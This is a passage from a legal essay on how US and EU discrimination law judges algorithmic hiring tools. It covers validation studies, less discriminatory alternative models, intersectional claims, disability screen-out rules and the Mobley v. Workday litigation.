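Title VII requires the employer to show that its practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", but Congress did not define "job related" or "business necessity".

Job-relatedness means relevance to the specific job being filled. A retail chain that tests applicants for store manager on verbal reasoning has to connect that skill to running one of its stores. It can't defend the test by arguing that bright people make better employees in general.

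Courts disagree about how strict the necessity requirement is. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the EEOC that some courts ask only for a "manifest relationship" between a requirement and the job, while others want a significant correlation with important parts of the work. In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), the Third Circuit set a stricter test, holding that a cut-off with a disparate impact must reflect the minimum needed to do the job successfully. Philadelphia's transit police had required applicants to run a mile and a half in twelve minutes, which most of the women who tried could not do. The agency won a second appeal in 2002 with evidence that slower runners did much worse at the physical tasks of the job. Under *Lanning*, a company that interviews only the fifty highest scorers would struggle to defend a disparate impact if the applicant ranked two-hundredth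 could also have done the work.

At the other extreme, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote in 2026 that a practice need only be a rational way of serving a valid purpose. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) notes that this reading does not bind the courts.

### The validation study in *Albemarle*

The leading case on what counts as proof is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). Albemarle ran a paper mill with about 650 employees and had reserved its skilled lines of work for white people until 1964. Applicants for those lines had to pass two general intelligence tests, one nonverbal and one verbal. The company had simply adopted the national norm as the pass mark for the verbal test.

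Four months before trial, the Albemarle Paper Company hired an industrial psychologist to show that its tests were job related. He spent half a day at the mill and designed a study, which company officials carried out without him. They tested 105 current employees in ten groups of jobs. Two supervisors compared each employee with the others in the group and chose who "did a better job". The psychologist then found several statistically significant correlations between the test scores and the supervisors' rankings. The trial court accepted the study.

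The Supreme Court found the study inadequate. It objected that the nonverbal test had significant correlations in only three of eight lines of work, and that nobody had analysed which skills the jobs required. The supervisors' instructions were too vague to show what they had been judging. Most of the jobs studied were near the top of their lines, although new employees started lower down. The 105 employees studied were experienced and all but four were white, whereas the applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white.

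A vendor could easily repeat all of these mistakes even if the correlation in its brochure were real. It might, for example, train a model on the performance ratings of a client's senior staff and then sell it to screen school leavers for several jobs.

### Three kinds of validity

Three years after *Albemarle*, the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) set out three ways to validate a selection procedure. The Guidelines are no longer in force, but decades of case law rely on them.

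Criterion-related validity requires data showing that scores predict, or correlate significantly with, important elements of job performance. The retail chain could score 500 applicants, hire without looking at the scores, and a year later compare each new manager's score with that manager's stock losses and staff turnover. Most machine-learning tools would need this kind of evidence because they are designed to predict an outcome.

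Content validity requires the procedure itself to represent important aspects of the job. For example, the chain might ask candidates to draw up a week's staff rota, then use software to count the uncovered shifts in each one. The chain can't rely on content validity in this way for a model that scores CVs, because a CV is not a sample of a manager's work.

Construct validity concerns a characteristic that matters for the job, such as conscientiousness. The version of the rules for federal contractors, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), requires empirical evidence both that the procedure measures the characteristic and that the characteristic is related to important work. If a video interview tool infers conscientiousness from an applicant's speech, its vendor may be able to cite psychologists for the claim that conscientious managers do better, but the vendor must also show that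 the tool measures conscientiousness.

A language model that is given only a written instruction to score CVs out of ten comes with none of this evidence for the job in question, so someone has to collect it.

How an employer uses the scores also matters. Under the Guidelines, evidence that was good enough to justify using a test as pass/fail might not be good enough to justify ranking candidates by score, if ranking had a greater adverse impact. Cut-off scores were normally supposed to match ordinary expectations of acceptable work. Validation also involved extensive paperwork. The Office of Legal Counsel counted 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity.

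An employer that hired an expert to support its test could still lose in court. In *Ernst v. City of Chicago* (2016), women who had failed a physical test for paramedics challenged the consultant's study supporting it. The study had compared test results with performance on simulated tasks rather than on the job. The Seventh Circuit reversed the judgment for the city and directed one for the women. Advocate Magazine's *Disparate-impact claims in employment and housing* praises the court for carefully applying the Guidelines.

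### A weaker test for age

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act allows practices based on a "reasonable factor other than age". It does not require business necessity, and the Guidelines never applied to age. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), Jackson, Mississippi, had given proportionately larger raises to police officers with less than five years' service, most of whom were young, to bring their pay into line with neighbouring forces. The Supreme Court held that older workers can bring disparate impact claims, but the older officers who sued lost because the city had a reasonable basis for the raises. It did not matter whether the city could have reached its goal in a way that harmed older officers less.

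*Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008) placed the burden of proving reasonableness on the employer, while confirming that the employer need not show necessity. Managers at the laboratory had scored employees on performance, flexibility and critical skills, added points for length of service, and used the totals to choose whom to lay off. Of the 31 people who lost their jobs, 30 were 40 or older.

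Suppose a tool marks down applicants who have not used a certain program in the past two years, and this excludes many people over 50. It is disputed whether applicants can bring a claim over this effect. If they can, the employer would have to prove that it is reasonable to look for recent experience with the program. It wouldn't have to show that a two-day course could not have taught older applicants the same skill.

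### Does a predictive model validate itself?

Barocas and Selbst argued in 2016 that Title VII "would appear to bless" much of data mining. Courts and the Guidelines accept a practice that predicts job performance, and developers build these models to make such predictions. Once a court agrees that the target variable matters to the job, there is little left to prove. In testimony to the EEOC, Barocas and Selbst divided the troublesome models into those that are "not good enough", because their data is flawed, and those that are "too good", because they accurately pick up real inequalities.

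Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would soon quit, found that distance from home to work was one of the best predictors. It stopped using distance because it knew that distance was linked to race. Other companies continued to use it.

Kim rejected their conclusion. If an employer could meet its burden by pointing to a correlation, she wrote, the defence would be a tautology, since finding correlations is all that data mining does. She would require the employer to prove that its model is statistically valid, meaning that no errors, gaps or bad choices in the data had distorted the results. The employer would also have to show that the model is meaningful by explaining what it measures and why that matters. One study, for example, had found that people who liked curly fries on Facebook tended to be more intelligent. An employer that wants intelligent staff could cite the correlation,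 but nobody knows why it exists or whether it will last. Kim would not let an employer justify a model by statistics alone if the model is too opaque to explain.

*Incomprehensible Discrimination*, a reply to Barocas and Selbst written as a fictional court opinion, takes a similar position and would require the employer to explain the correlation as well as prove it. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* proposes that courts focus less on statistical significance and more on whether the developer began with a proper analysis of the job.

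The word "tautology" is a slight overstatement. A model always fits its training data but may fail on new applicants, and testing it on people outside that data will expose many accidental correlations, perhaps including the one involving curly fries. Such testing does not help if the target variable itself is wrong.

### When the target is biased

The retail chain's first model, which learned from old hiring decisions to mark down career breaks, would appear reasonably accurate in a validation study. In the chain's records, the gap in hiring rates between applicants with and without a break has a *z* of about 3.4, which chance alone would rarely produce, but the break had no bearing on ability.

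Existing law can resolve this case, because being hired is not an element of job performance. The chain has shown that its software agrees with its recruiters, which would justify the software only if the recruiters had been right. The correlation is also very weak, at about −0.08 on the measure that Albemarle's expert used, which runs from −1 to 1. With thousands of applicants, a correlation this small is easily statistically significant, but the Guidelines warned that agencies would look closely at small correlations from large studies if the adverse impact was large.

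Supervisors' ratings are harder to dismiss because they concern performance. Imagine 100 male and 100 female managers, of whom 60 in each group are good at the job. The supervisors recognise all 60 good men but only 40 of the good women. One model classifies all 200 managers correctly, and another reproduces the supervisors' ratings. Measured against those ratings, the first model scores 90%, because it disagrees with them about 20 women. The second scores 100%, so an employer that chose between the models by validating them against the ratings would pick the biased one.

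Barocas and Selbst argued that a model trained on biased data scores well on standard tests because there is no unbiased data to test it against. They doubted that a court would reject such a model unless someone could find the mechanism behind the disparity.

*Albemarle* helps claimants challenge a tool even when its scores correlate with performance ratings. The company showed significant correlations between test scores and supervisors' rankings but still lost, partly because nobody could tell what the rankings measured. The Court quoted the EEOC guidelines of the time, which said that employers should examine ratings closely for signs of bias. An employer can do that by comparing the ratings with records that depend less on opinion, such as stock losses. Those records may also mislead, because if a hostile workplace made women's jobs harder, their results would actually be worse, and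 a model trained on those results would learn to predict worse results for women.

So Barocas and Selbst are too pessimistic about bad targets, at least where the applicant can get the data. Their argument is stronger for distance from work, because an employer could honestly prove that quitting is costly and that distance predicts it. Kim's demand for an explanation wouldn't stop this employer either, since a long commute is an obvious reason to quit.

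### The applicants whom nobody hired

An employer that wrongly rejects an applicant does not discover the mistake, as Kim pointed out, because it never sees that person work. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A bank that wrongly blocks a card payment, by contrast, soon hears from its customer.

Suppose the chain's tool passes 200 of 1,000 applicants, the chain hires them all, and 150 do well, a success rate of 75%. If 75% of the 800 rejected applicants would also have done well, the tool is no better than choosing at random. And if it rejects women who would have done well more often than men who would have, the chain can't tell from the records of the 200 it hired.

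The courts in *Griggs* and *Albemarle* had some evidence of how rejected applicants might have performed, because longer-serving employees were doing the work without having passed the tests. When Albemarle tested its senior staff, some scored far below the pass mark. A company that has screened every applicant with software since it opened has no employees who were hired without passing the screening.

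An employer could learn how low scorers perform on the job by interviewing and hiring a small random sample of them, or by running the tool for a year without showing recruiters the scores. The second method gives only a partial answer, because recruiters reject people too. Both methods cost money, and an employer that has tried neither has weak evidence about the applicants its tool rejects, who are the most likely to sue.

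### Justification in the EU

The European test comes from *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986). Bilka, a German department store, gave pensions to part-time staff only if they had worked full time for at least 15 years, which excluded far more women than men. Bilka said it wanted to discourage part-time work because part-timers tended to refuse shifts in the late afternoon and on Saturdays. The European Court of Justice held that the rule was lawful only if it met "a real need on the part of the undertaking", was suited to that need and necessary to meet it. It left the German courts to decide whether the rule passed this test. The defence of objective justification in the modern directives is a shorter version of the test.

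*Kalliri*, a later case about the Greek police's minimum height for recruits, shows how much an employer can be asked to prove. The CJEU accepted that a police force may want physically capable recruits. But some police work requires little strength, height is a poor guide to fitness, and the force could have tested fitness directly. The Greek coast guard and armed forces also admitted women ten centimetres below the police minimum. A hiring model that uses a loose proxy for a skill the employer could test directly has the same weakness.

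In *CHEZ*, the case about electricity meters in Roma districts, the EU Court of Justice added a final balancing step. Even if no milder measure would achieve the aim, the harm must not be disproportionate to it. A tool that raised the share of successful managers from 70% to 72% but cut the number of women hired by a third might fail this step, even if every number in its validation study were correct.

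In *Hill and Stapleton* (1998), a case about civil servants who had shared jobs, the court held that an employer can't justify discrimination solely because avoiding it would cost more. That makes it hard to defend a tool by arguing that it saves recruiters' time.

The European Court of Justice addressed biased assessments of work in *Danfoss* (1989). Danish employers had awarded pay supplements partly for the quality of an employee's work. The court found it inconceivable that women's work would generally be of lower quality. If assessments of quality systematically favoured men, the employer must have misapplied the criterion and could not use it to justify the difference in pay. By the same reasoning, if a company's model predicts supervisors' ratings and those ratings are systematically lower for women, the company would have to explain the difference before it could rely on the ratings.

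| | US: race, sex, religion | US: age | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the employer prove? | That the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | That it rests on a reasonable factor other than age | A legitimate aim, and means that are appropriate and necessary |
| Does a better alternative defeat the defence? | Yes, if the claimant proves it and the employer refuses it | No | Yes; the employer must show that nothing milder would do |
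| Does a court weigh the harm against the benefit? | Not as a separate step | No | Yes |

The European test is stricter on paper, but it is also vaguer. The EU has nothing like the Guidelines' rules for validation studies, and the CJEU usually leaves the final assessment to a national judge, who may accept a plausible explanation without asking for figures.

A careful employer would therefore prepare much the same file in the EU as in the US. The retail chain's file would contain an analysis of what store managers do, a reason for choosing the target variable, checks on that target for bias, and results for new applicants at the chain's own stores, reported separately for men and women. The EU file also needs a comparison with the methods the chain decided not to use, such as a work sample, a lower cut-off or a different model.

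### Two models, equally accurate

In the United States, the applicant must make that comparison. If the employer proves business necessity, she can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists and that the employer "refuses to adopt" it. How good the alternative must be is unsettled. In 1991 Congress referred to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*, but Kim notes that courts had already disagreed about the standard before then.

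The Guidelines had set a stricter standard for employers, who were supposed to look for alternatives as part of any validation study and, if two procedures were "substantially equally valid", use the one with less adverse impact. But this did not help claimants much in court. King and Wang (2024) wrote that no plaintiff appeared ever to have persuaded a court that an alternative would serve the employer's interest in making valid selections efficiently. Most plaintiffs lack the data, money and expertise to design one. The Boston police officers who challenged the hair test for cocaine came closer than most. In 2016 the First Circuit held that they had enough evidence to go to trial on their proposed alternative, a series of random urine tests for officers who failed the hair test.

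Software could make alternatives much easier to find, because a developer can train a thousand models in an afternoon. Many will be equally accurate but misjudge different people, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the retail chain, and 300 in each group would do the job well.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Men who pass | 370 | 340 |
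| Women who pass | 259 | 289 |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Good candidates who pass | 465 of 600 | 465 of 600 |
| Unsuitable candidates who pass | 164 | 164 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |

Model B passes 30 women in place of 30 of the men whom model A passes. Ten people in each group of 30 would have done well. Both models therefore give the chain a shortlist of the same length with the same number of good managers, so it has no business reason to prefer model A. This is possible because neither model distinguishes well between candidates near the cut-off, and slightly different weights put different people on either side of it.

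Model B still leaves a statistically significant disparity, with a *z* of about 2.5, but the statute does not require an alternative to eliminate the disparity, only to reduce it. In the EU, the existence of model B would count directly against the employer, which could hardly claim that model A was necessary. Whether the chain may use applicants' sex to find model B is a separate legal question.

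*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), by Emily Black, Logan Koepke and colleagues including Kim and Barocas, argues from multiplicity that if alternatives usually exist, and only the company has the data and means to find them, the law should require it to make a reasonable search before it uses a model. This would close the largest gap in the US rule. Currently, an employer that bought a finished product and never asked about alternatives can say that it never refused to adopt one.

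### How far can a search go?

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) examines what such a duty could reasonably demand. It starts with the definition, which is more complicated than the two-model example implies. Accuracy and disparity are always measured on a particular set of people, and with hindsight anyone can find a model that looks better. For example, a rule could select exactly those past applicants who succeeded, and every applicant since. It would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new data, but it would be useless for choosing among new applicants.

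No formula separates this absurd rule from an ordinary model that fits its data too closely. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that people could reasonably *expect* to be at least as accurate as the original, with a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. A claimant who proposes replacing an employer's simple model with a huge neural network, tuned to the employer's own records, should have to explain why the network would work on future applicants.

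Timing matters for the same reason. Suppose models A and B looked identical when the chain tested them, and the difference appeared only after a year of real applications. Laufer and colleagues would judge the chain's past conduct by what it could have known at the start. They concede that a court trying to prevent future harm should use all the data, and they don't resolve the tension between these two standards.

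They then took up two excuses that a company might offer. One is that accuracy and equality inevitably conflict. They measured a model's usefulness as the share of good candidates it passes, minus *λ* times the share of unsuitable candidates it passes, where *λ* reflects how much the employer minds the second kind of mistake. If group 1 has the larger share of good candidates, a rule with no disparity can match any model whose usefulness is at or below

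$$U^{*} = 1-\min\left[\frac{n_1}{n_+},\ \frac{\lambda\, n_2}{n_-}\right](b_1-b_2)$$

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups, *n*₊ and *n*₋ the numbers of good and unsuitable candidates, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ the shares of good candidates in each group. Suppose that 350 of 1,000 men and 250 of 1,000 women would do the job well, and that *λ* is 1. Someone who knew every applicant's future could pass those 600 people and equalise the pass rates by adding 100 unsuitable women. This would lower the score by 100/1,400, or 0.07, so *U*\* is 0.93. Models A and B both score about 0.66. A conflict between accuracy and equality is therefore unavoidable only for tools far better than these.

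Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that the result is weaker than it sounds. It shows that a rule without disparity exists in theory, for someone with perfect knowledge, but not that a developer could learn that rule from CVs.

If the law ignores trivial improvements, a company also can't defend its model by arguing that the least discriminatory one takes too long to find. Finding that model is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. But Laufer and colleagues proved that a company with full information about the applicants can efficiently find a model as close to the best as it likes.

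They tested a search that took little effort. They retrained ordinary models with small random changes, picked the one out of 100 with the smallest gap in selection rates, and checked it on fresh data. On a dataset recording who earned more than $50,000 a year, the gap fell by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression and between 0.6 and 1.0 for random forests, which are collections of many decision trees. The random forests also became slightly more useful, while logistic regression became slightly less so. On a smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, they could not distinguish any improvement from chance.

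None of these experiments used hiring data, and the improvements were modest. The gap between men and women falls by six points from model A to model B, which is more than in any of the experiments. Searching directly for models with a smaller gap, instead of relying on random changes, might reduce it more.

On the income data, the model that looked least discriminatory in testing was actually the least discriminatory of the 100 between 30% and 73% of the time, depending on the method. On the German data, this happened about 1% of the time, no better than choosing at random. An honest company will therefore often have tested and discarded a model that later turns out to be fairer, so courts should be cautious about treating such a model as evidence of bad faith.

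*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether any alternative exists, which allows for limited data. Its definition is stricter, since the alternative must be at least as accurate for each group separately. Model B would fail this requirement because, although it makes ten fewer mistakes about men than model A, it makes ten more about women, as 20 of the 30 extra women it passes are unsuitable. Title VII contains no such condition, and adding it would prevent a rejected woman from relying on model B as an alternative.

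A duty to search also gives developers a number to aim at. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, warn that tests based on selection rates become easier to game once developers use them as targets while building a model. The retail chain could keep model A and pass 37 more women, chosen at random from those the model had rejected. This would raise its impact ratio from 0.70 to exactly 0.80, but most of the 37 would be unsuitable, and the interviewers could reject them later.

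## Do the protected categories fit the groups that models disadvantage?

An employer that checks its screening tool for bias usually compares women with men and, separately, Black applicants with white ones. Those comparisons can miss the people the tool harms. It may give lower scores to Black women in particular, to people who share only a habit that has no name, or to one applicant whose stammer the speech software can't process.

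### Combined characteristics

Suppose 400 people apply for a job, 100 from each of four groups, and a tool passes these numbers:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 32 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 82 of 200 (41%) |
| White applicants | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Total | 82 of 200 (41%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 182 of 400 |

The impact ratio is 0.82 for both women and Black applicants. Both figures satisfy the four-fifths rule, and neither gap is statistically significant (*z* is 1.8). But only 32% of Black women pass, compared with 50% of everyone else, which gives a ratio of 0.64 and a *z* of 3.1. If the tool instead passed 50 white women, 50 Black men, 30 Black women and 30 white men, the totals would show no disparity at all, because selection rates would be identical for women and men, and for Black and white applicants.

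Disparate treatment law can handle combinations of protected traits fairly easily, because it concerns how each individual is treated. If a model deducts points only from Black women, changing either a Black woman's race or her sex would raise her score, so both are but-for causes under the test in *Bostock*. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), a company refused to hire mothers of pre-school children but hired fathers of children the same age. The company could not defend this policy by showing that most of the people it hired for the job were women.

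The same reasoning applies to direct discrimination in the EU. Howard (2024), in *Intersectional discrimination and EU law*, gives the example of an employer that turns down young women because they might have children, and doubts that a claim based on sex alone or age alone would succeed. That seems too pessimistic. A young man with the same CV would have got the job, so the woman's sex made the difference.

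Combinations of protected categories are harder to handle when a claim depends on group statistics, because someone has to decide which groups count. In an early US case, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis*, five Black women sued over layoffs that began with the most recently hired workers. Black women had little seniority because the company had hired hardly any before Title VII. The trial court noted that the company had long employed women, though those women were white, and ruled in 1976 that the plaintiffs could sue over race or sex "but not a combination of both". The appeals court affirmed in part in 1977 without fully adopting that reasoning.

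The Fifth Circuit took the opposite view in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980). Dafro Jefferies, a Black woman, said her employer had denied her a promotion because of her race and sex together. The court held that an employer's fair treatment of Black men and white women does not rule out discrimination against Black women. *The Shortcomings of Title VII for the Black Female Plaintiff* (Pappoe, 2019) explains the court's concern that Black women would otherwise have no workable remedy. In *Frappied v. Affinity Black Hawk* (2020), the Tenth Circuit let women over 40 bring a disparate impact claim under Title VII, although a different statute covers age. A Black woman rejected by the tool in the table would therefore have a reasonable chance of persuading an American court to consider the 0.64.

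She would still face a statistical problem. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, two age bands and the presence or absence of a disability make 40 combinations, so 400 applicants would average ten per combination. If an analyst tests all 40 at the usual 5% level, about two will show a statistically significant disparity by chance, even if the tool is fair. A claimant who can say in advance why Black women are likely to do badly, for instance because the training data contained few of them, has a stronger case than one who tested combinations until she found a disparity.

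### *Parris* and the Pay Transparency Directive

The CJEU was less receptive in *Parris* (2016). The pension scheme at Trinity College Dublin provided for a member's surviving partner only if the couple had married or entered a civil partnership before the member turned 60. Parris and his partner of over 30 years entered a civil partnership in the United Kingdom in 2009, when he was 63, and Ireland did not recognise it until 2011. Parris could never have met the condition, whereas a straight colleague of his age could have met it by marrying, and a much younger gay colleague still could.

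Advocate General Kokott, who advised the court, thought this was indirect discrimination on the combined grounds of age and sexual orientation. The judges disagreed and rejected each claim separately. They found no discrimination by sexual orientation, partly because Ireland had been free to decide when to recognise same-sex partnerships, and no age discrimination, because the age limit fell within an exception for occupational pensions. They then refused to recognise a "new category of discrimination" (quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons) arising from the combination.

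On this reading, the tool with identical totals for each sex and each race would not indirectly discriminate against Black women. EU law has no fixed threshold, so with the figures in the table, a claimant could at least argue that 41% against 50% is a particular disadvantage for women or for Black applicants.

Howard argues that *Parris* depended on its particular facts, because the directive leaves marital status to the Member States, and that later judgments suggest a different approach. In *EB* (2019), for example, an Austrian police officer had been punished in the 1970s for an attempted sexual offence involving males. The court noted that the law of the time treated gay men more harshly than both heterosexuals and lesbians. But *EB* succeeded as a claim about sexual orientation alone, so it does not contradict the rule in *Parris* that at least one ground must succeed by itself.

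EU legislators have since used the word "intersectional", which the judges avoided. Under the Pay Transparency Directive (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023), discrimination includes "intersectional discrimination", which is based on a combination of sex and another protected ground. Member States had to write the directive into national law by 7 June 2026, according to the European Parliament.

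The directive does much less for rejected applicants than the definition suggests. It is about pay and covers job applicants only for the purposes of Article 5, which mainly requires employers to tell applicants the salary and not ask what they earned before. Article 5 also requires employers to recruit without discriminating, so as not to undermine equal pay, and a claimant might try to rely on that. The combination of grounds must include sex, so the directive would not help Parris. Employers also need not collect data on any ground other than sex, so they need not count Black women separately.

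Whether the directive affects hiring law more widely depends on how courts read the reference in its preamble to "removing any doubt" under the existing framework. Howard sees the new definition as a reason to interpret all the equality directives the same way. An employer would reply that the legislators could have included recruitment but chose to address only pay.

### Groups that the model invents

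Evolv, which found that commuting distance predicts who quits, also found that people who applied using a browser they had installed themselves, such as Firefox or Chrome, tended to stay longer than people who used the computer's default browser. A model might therefore mark down applicants who use the default browser, and no statute protects users of a particular browser. It might just as easily mark down people who upload their CVs at night or have had unusual careers.

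Sandra Wachter argues in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) that such groups deserve protection anyway. She tried three routes to bringing them within existing law and concedes that none of them leads there directly. Her own proposal starts from the idea that equality law protects traits that people cannot change. A group created by an algorithm can be just as hard to leave, she argues, for five reasons:

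- Opacity: applicants don't know that the group exists or that they are in it.
- Vagueness: what they can learn is too general to act on.
- Instability: the criteria may change whenever the developer retrains the model.
- Involuntariness and invisibility: the data may come from things people neither control nor notice, such as eye movements.
- Lack of a social concept: there may be no human word for what the members have in common.

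The usual objection is that sorting people by irrelevant traits may be foolish but isn't legally discrimination. Weerts and colleagues adopt the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, under which discrimination concerns "socially salient" groups, whose membership affects how people treat one another in many areas of life. Race is salient in this sense, unlike choice of browser. A second objection is that every selection rule creates a group of people it rejects, so protecting all such groups would require an employer to justify every rejection.

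European judges have been unwilling to add even obesity, a plainly salient trait, to the list of protected grounds. Karsten Kaltoft, a Danish childminder, said that his municipality had dismissed him because he was obese. In *FOA* (2014), the CJEU held that EU law does not forbid discrimination based on obesity as such, although obesity can count as a disability if it limits someone at work over a long period. A claim on behalf of Internet Explorer users, whose shared trait is much less salient, would be very unlikely to succeed.

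Wachter is right that these applicants have a grievance, but most of her five reasons concern secrecy. An applicant who knew that the browser mattered could easily switch to another. Rules requiring employers to disclose their criteria would address the secrecy directly, without adding a protected ground for every pattern a model finds. Eye movements are a better example for her theory, since disclosure would not help anyone control them.

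A strange criterion may also be a proxy for a protected characteristic. If blind applicants need a certain browser for their screen-reading software, a penalty for using that browser disadvantages them. Unusual career paths are more common among immigrants, carers and people who have been seriously ill. An applicant in a group defined only by a model's criteria should therefore first check whether that group overlaps with a protected one.

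### The same model at many employers

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman consider a harm that doesn't depend on group membership. They argue that one employer's arbitrary decision is not usually a serious moral wrong, since the applicant can try elsewhere, but that it becomes one when many employers use the same model, or models trained on the same data, and all reject the same person for no good reason.

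If 1,000 equally good applicants each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer passes 20% of them, the employers pass 2,000 applications in total, however they choose. If they use unrelated arbitrary criteria, an applicant's chance of failing at all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so roughly 107 people are rejected everywhere. If all ten use the same model with the same cut-off, they all reject the same 800 people.

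Discrimination law treats the two cases alike, because each employer's selection rates for men and women can be the same in both. Creel and Hellman suggest breaking up the pattern, for example by adding some randomness to decisions, rather than simply demanding better reasons. This need not reduce accuracy where several models are equally accurate, as models A and B were for the retail chain.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a shared model caused a run of rejections. Derek Mobley, the first plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday*, says that more than 100 employers rejected him through Workday's platform. Workday replies that its accusers report the same results from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

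### Disability and the "screen out" rule

Disability covers people who may have nothing in common at work. A video interview tool might pass 450 of 900 applicants without disabilities and 48 of 100 with them. The impact ratio would be 0.96, even if the tool rejected all four of the disabled applicants who have a stammer. Four people are too few for a significance test to show much, and most employers don't have these figures because the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) generally bars them from asking about disabilities before making an offer.

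Under the ADA's rule against criteria that screen out "an individual with a disability", one person can bring a claim without group figures. She has to show that she has a disability, that she could do the job, with reasonable accommodation if necessary, and that the criterion counted against her because of the disability. The employer must then show that business necessity justifies the criterion and that no reasonable accommodation would have let her meet it.

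The EEOC applied the rule to software in guidance it published in May 2022 and removed from its website in January 2025. One example was a chatbot that rejects every applicant with a significant gap in employment. If the gap came from treatment for a disability, the chatbot may screen out the applicant because of that disability. The EEOC also warned that a vendor's checks for race and sex bias are little evidence of how a tool treats people with disabilities, because each disability is different.

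Jill Hughes, a plaintiff in *Mobley* who has asthma and has survived cancer, has made almost exactly this argument. HR Dive (2026) reported that Judge Rita Lin dismissed her ADA claim on 6 March 2026 because there were "no factual allegations" about how Workday's products disadvantaged people with physical disabilities, but allowed her to amend it. The amended complaint, filed three weeks later, alleged that the tools used employment gaps, medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment and recovery, which often accompany conditions such as cancer.

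On 22 June the judge let the claim go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the dispute was procedural. Workday said that Hughes did not have permission to add a theory about proxies, and the judge held that she did. The same lawyers say in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* that Workday did not argue that the new allegations were too weak. No court has therefore decided whether a career gap can support a claim of this kind against a screening tool.

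Under the screen-out rule, an applicant doesn't have to show that software detected her disability. This answers a doubt the employment lawyer Heather Bussing raised after the March ruling, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, about whether screening software could work out that someone has cancer or asthma. If Hughes stopped working for treatment and a tool marked her down for the gap, her disability lowered her score whether or not the tool inferred anything about her health. Workday's statement that its tools are not trained to identify disability is therefore a poor answer to this claim, though it is a good answer to a charge of disparate treatment. Hughes's main difficulty is proving that a tool scored her, that it penalised gaps and that the penalty affected the outcome. The argument also suits cancer better than asthma, because many people manage asthma without leaving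 work.

Mobley bases his own disability claim on personality tests. He has anxiety and depression, and says the platform's tests are likely to reveal such conditions and mark down people who have them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The plaintiffs now want to represent a nationwide class that includes disabled applicants, and Judge Lin will hear argument on 9 March 2027. The wording that lets one person bring a claim without group statistics may make it harder for the plaintiffs to represent a class, because a class needs questions that can be answered for all its members at once. An employment gap caused by chemotherapy has little in common with a low score on a personality test.

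### Reasonable accommodation

Both US and EU law require reasonable accommodation, which means adjusting the process for the individual. A candidate who stammers might answer in writing, and one with an employment gap for medical treatment might ask a recruiter to disregard it. The EU's Directive 2000/78 excuses an employer from adjustments that would impose a disproportionate burden, a limit similar to undue hardship under the ADA.

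Software makes it harder for disabled applicants to get reasonable accommodation. The ADA requires employers to accommodate only the limitations they know about, so an applicant normally has to ask. Someone who doesn't know that a tool measures pauses in her speech has no reason to ask for an alternative, and she may hear nothing before she is rejected. An employer can avoid much of this problem by telling applicants what each test measures and offering another way to take it.

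The EU has no separate screen-out rule, but the CJEU has reached similar results through the law on indirect discrimination. *HK Danmark* (2013) concerned a Danish law that let employers dismiss staff at short notice after 120 days of sick leave in a year. The court accepted that such a rule could disadvantage disabled workers, who are more likely to be ill, and left the Danish court to decide whether it was justified. A penalty for career gaps can disadvantage disabled applicants in much the same way. In *VL* (2021), the court also allowed comparisons between one group of disabled workers and another, so an employer can't answer a claim by the four applicants who stammer by pointing to the wheelchair users it hired.

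*Nobel Plastiques Ibérica* (2019) is the case closest to automated scoring. A Spanish company chose whom to dismiss by criteria that included low productivity, low versatility and frequent absence, and a worker with an elbow condition met all of them. The CJEU held that if she was disabled, dismissing her under these criteria was indirect discrimination unless the company had first made reasonable accommodation for her. An employer that ranked applicants by similar measures would have to make reasonable accommodation for disabled applicants before it calculated the scores.

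Hughes might nevertheless have a weaker claim in Europe than in California. The ADA expressly protects people with a record of a disability, including those who have recovered. The CJEU treats an illness as a disability if it causes a long-term limitation that hinders a person's working life. A survivor who is now entirely well may not meet that definition, even though the gap is still on her CV.

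## What have tests and audits of hiring tools found?

Researchers have studied hiring tools in two main ways, which support different legal claims. Some give a model the same CV under different names and compare its answers, which is relevant to disparate treatment and direct discrimination. Others compare how often a tool passes real applicants from different groups. These pass rates are relevant to disparate impact and indirect discrimination, but they do not show what causes a gap between groups.

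### The same CV under another name

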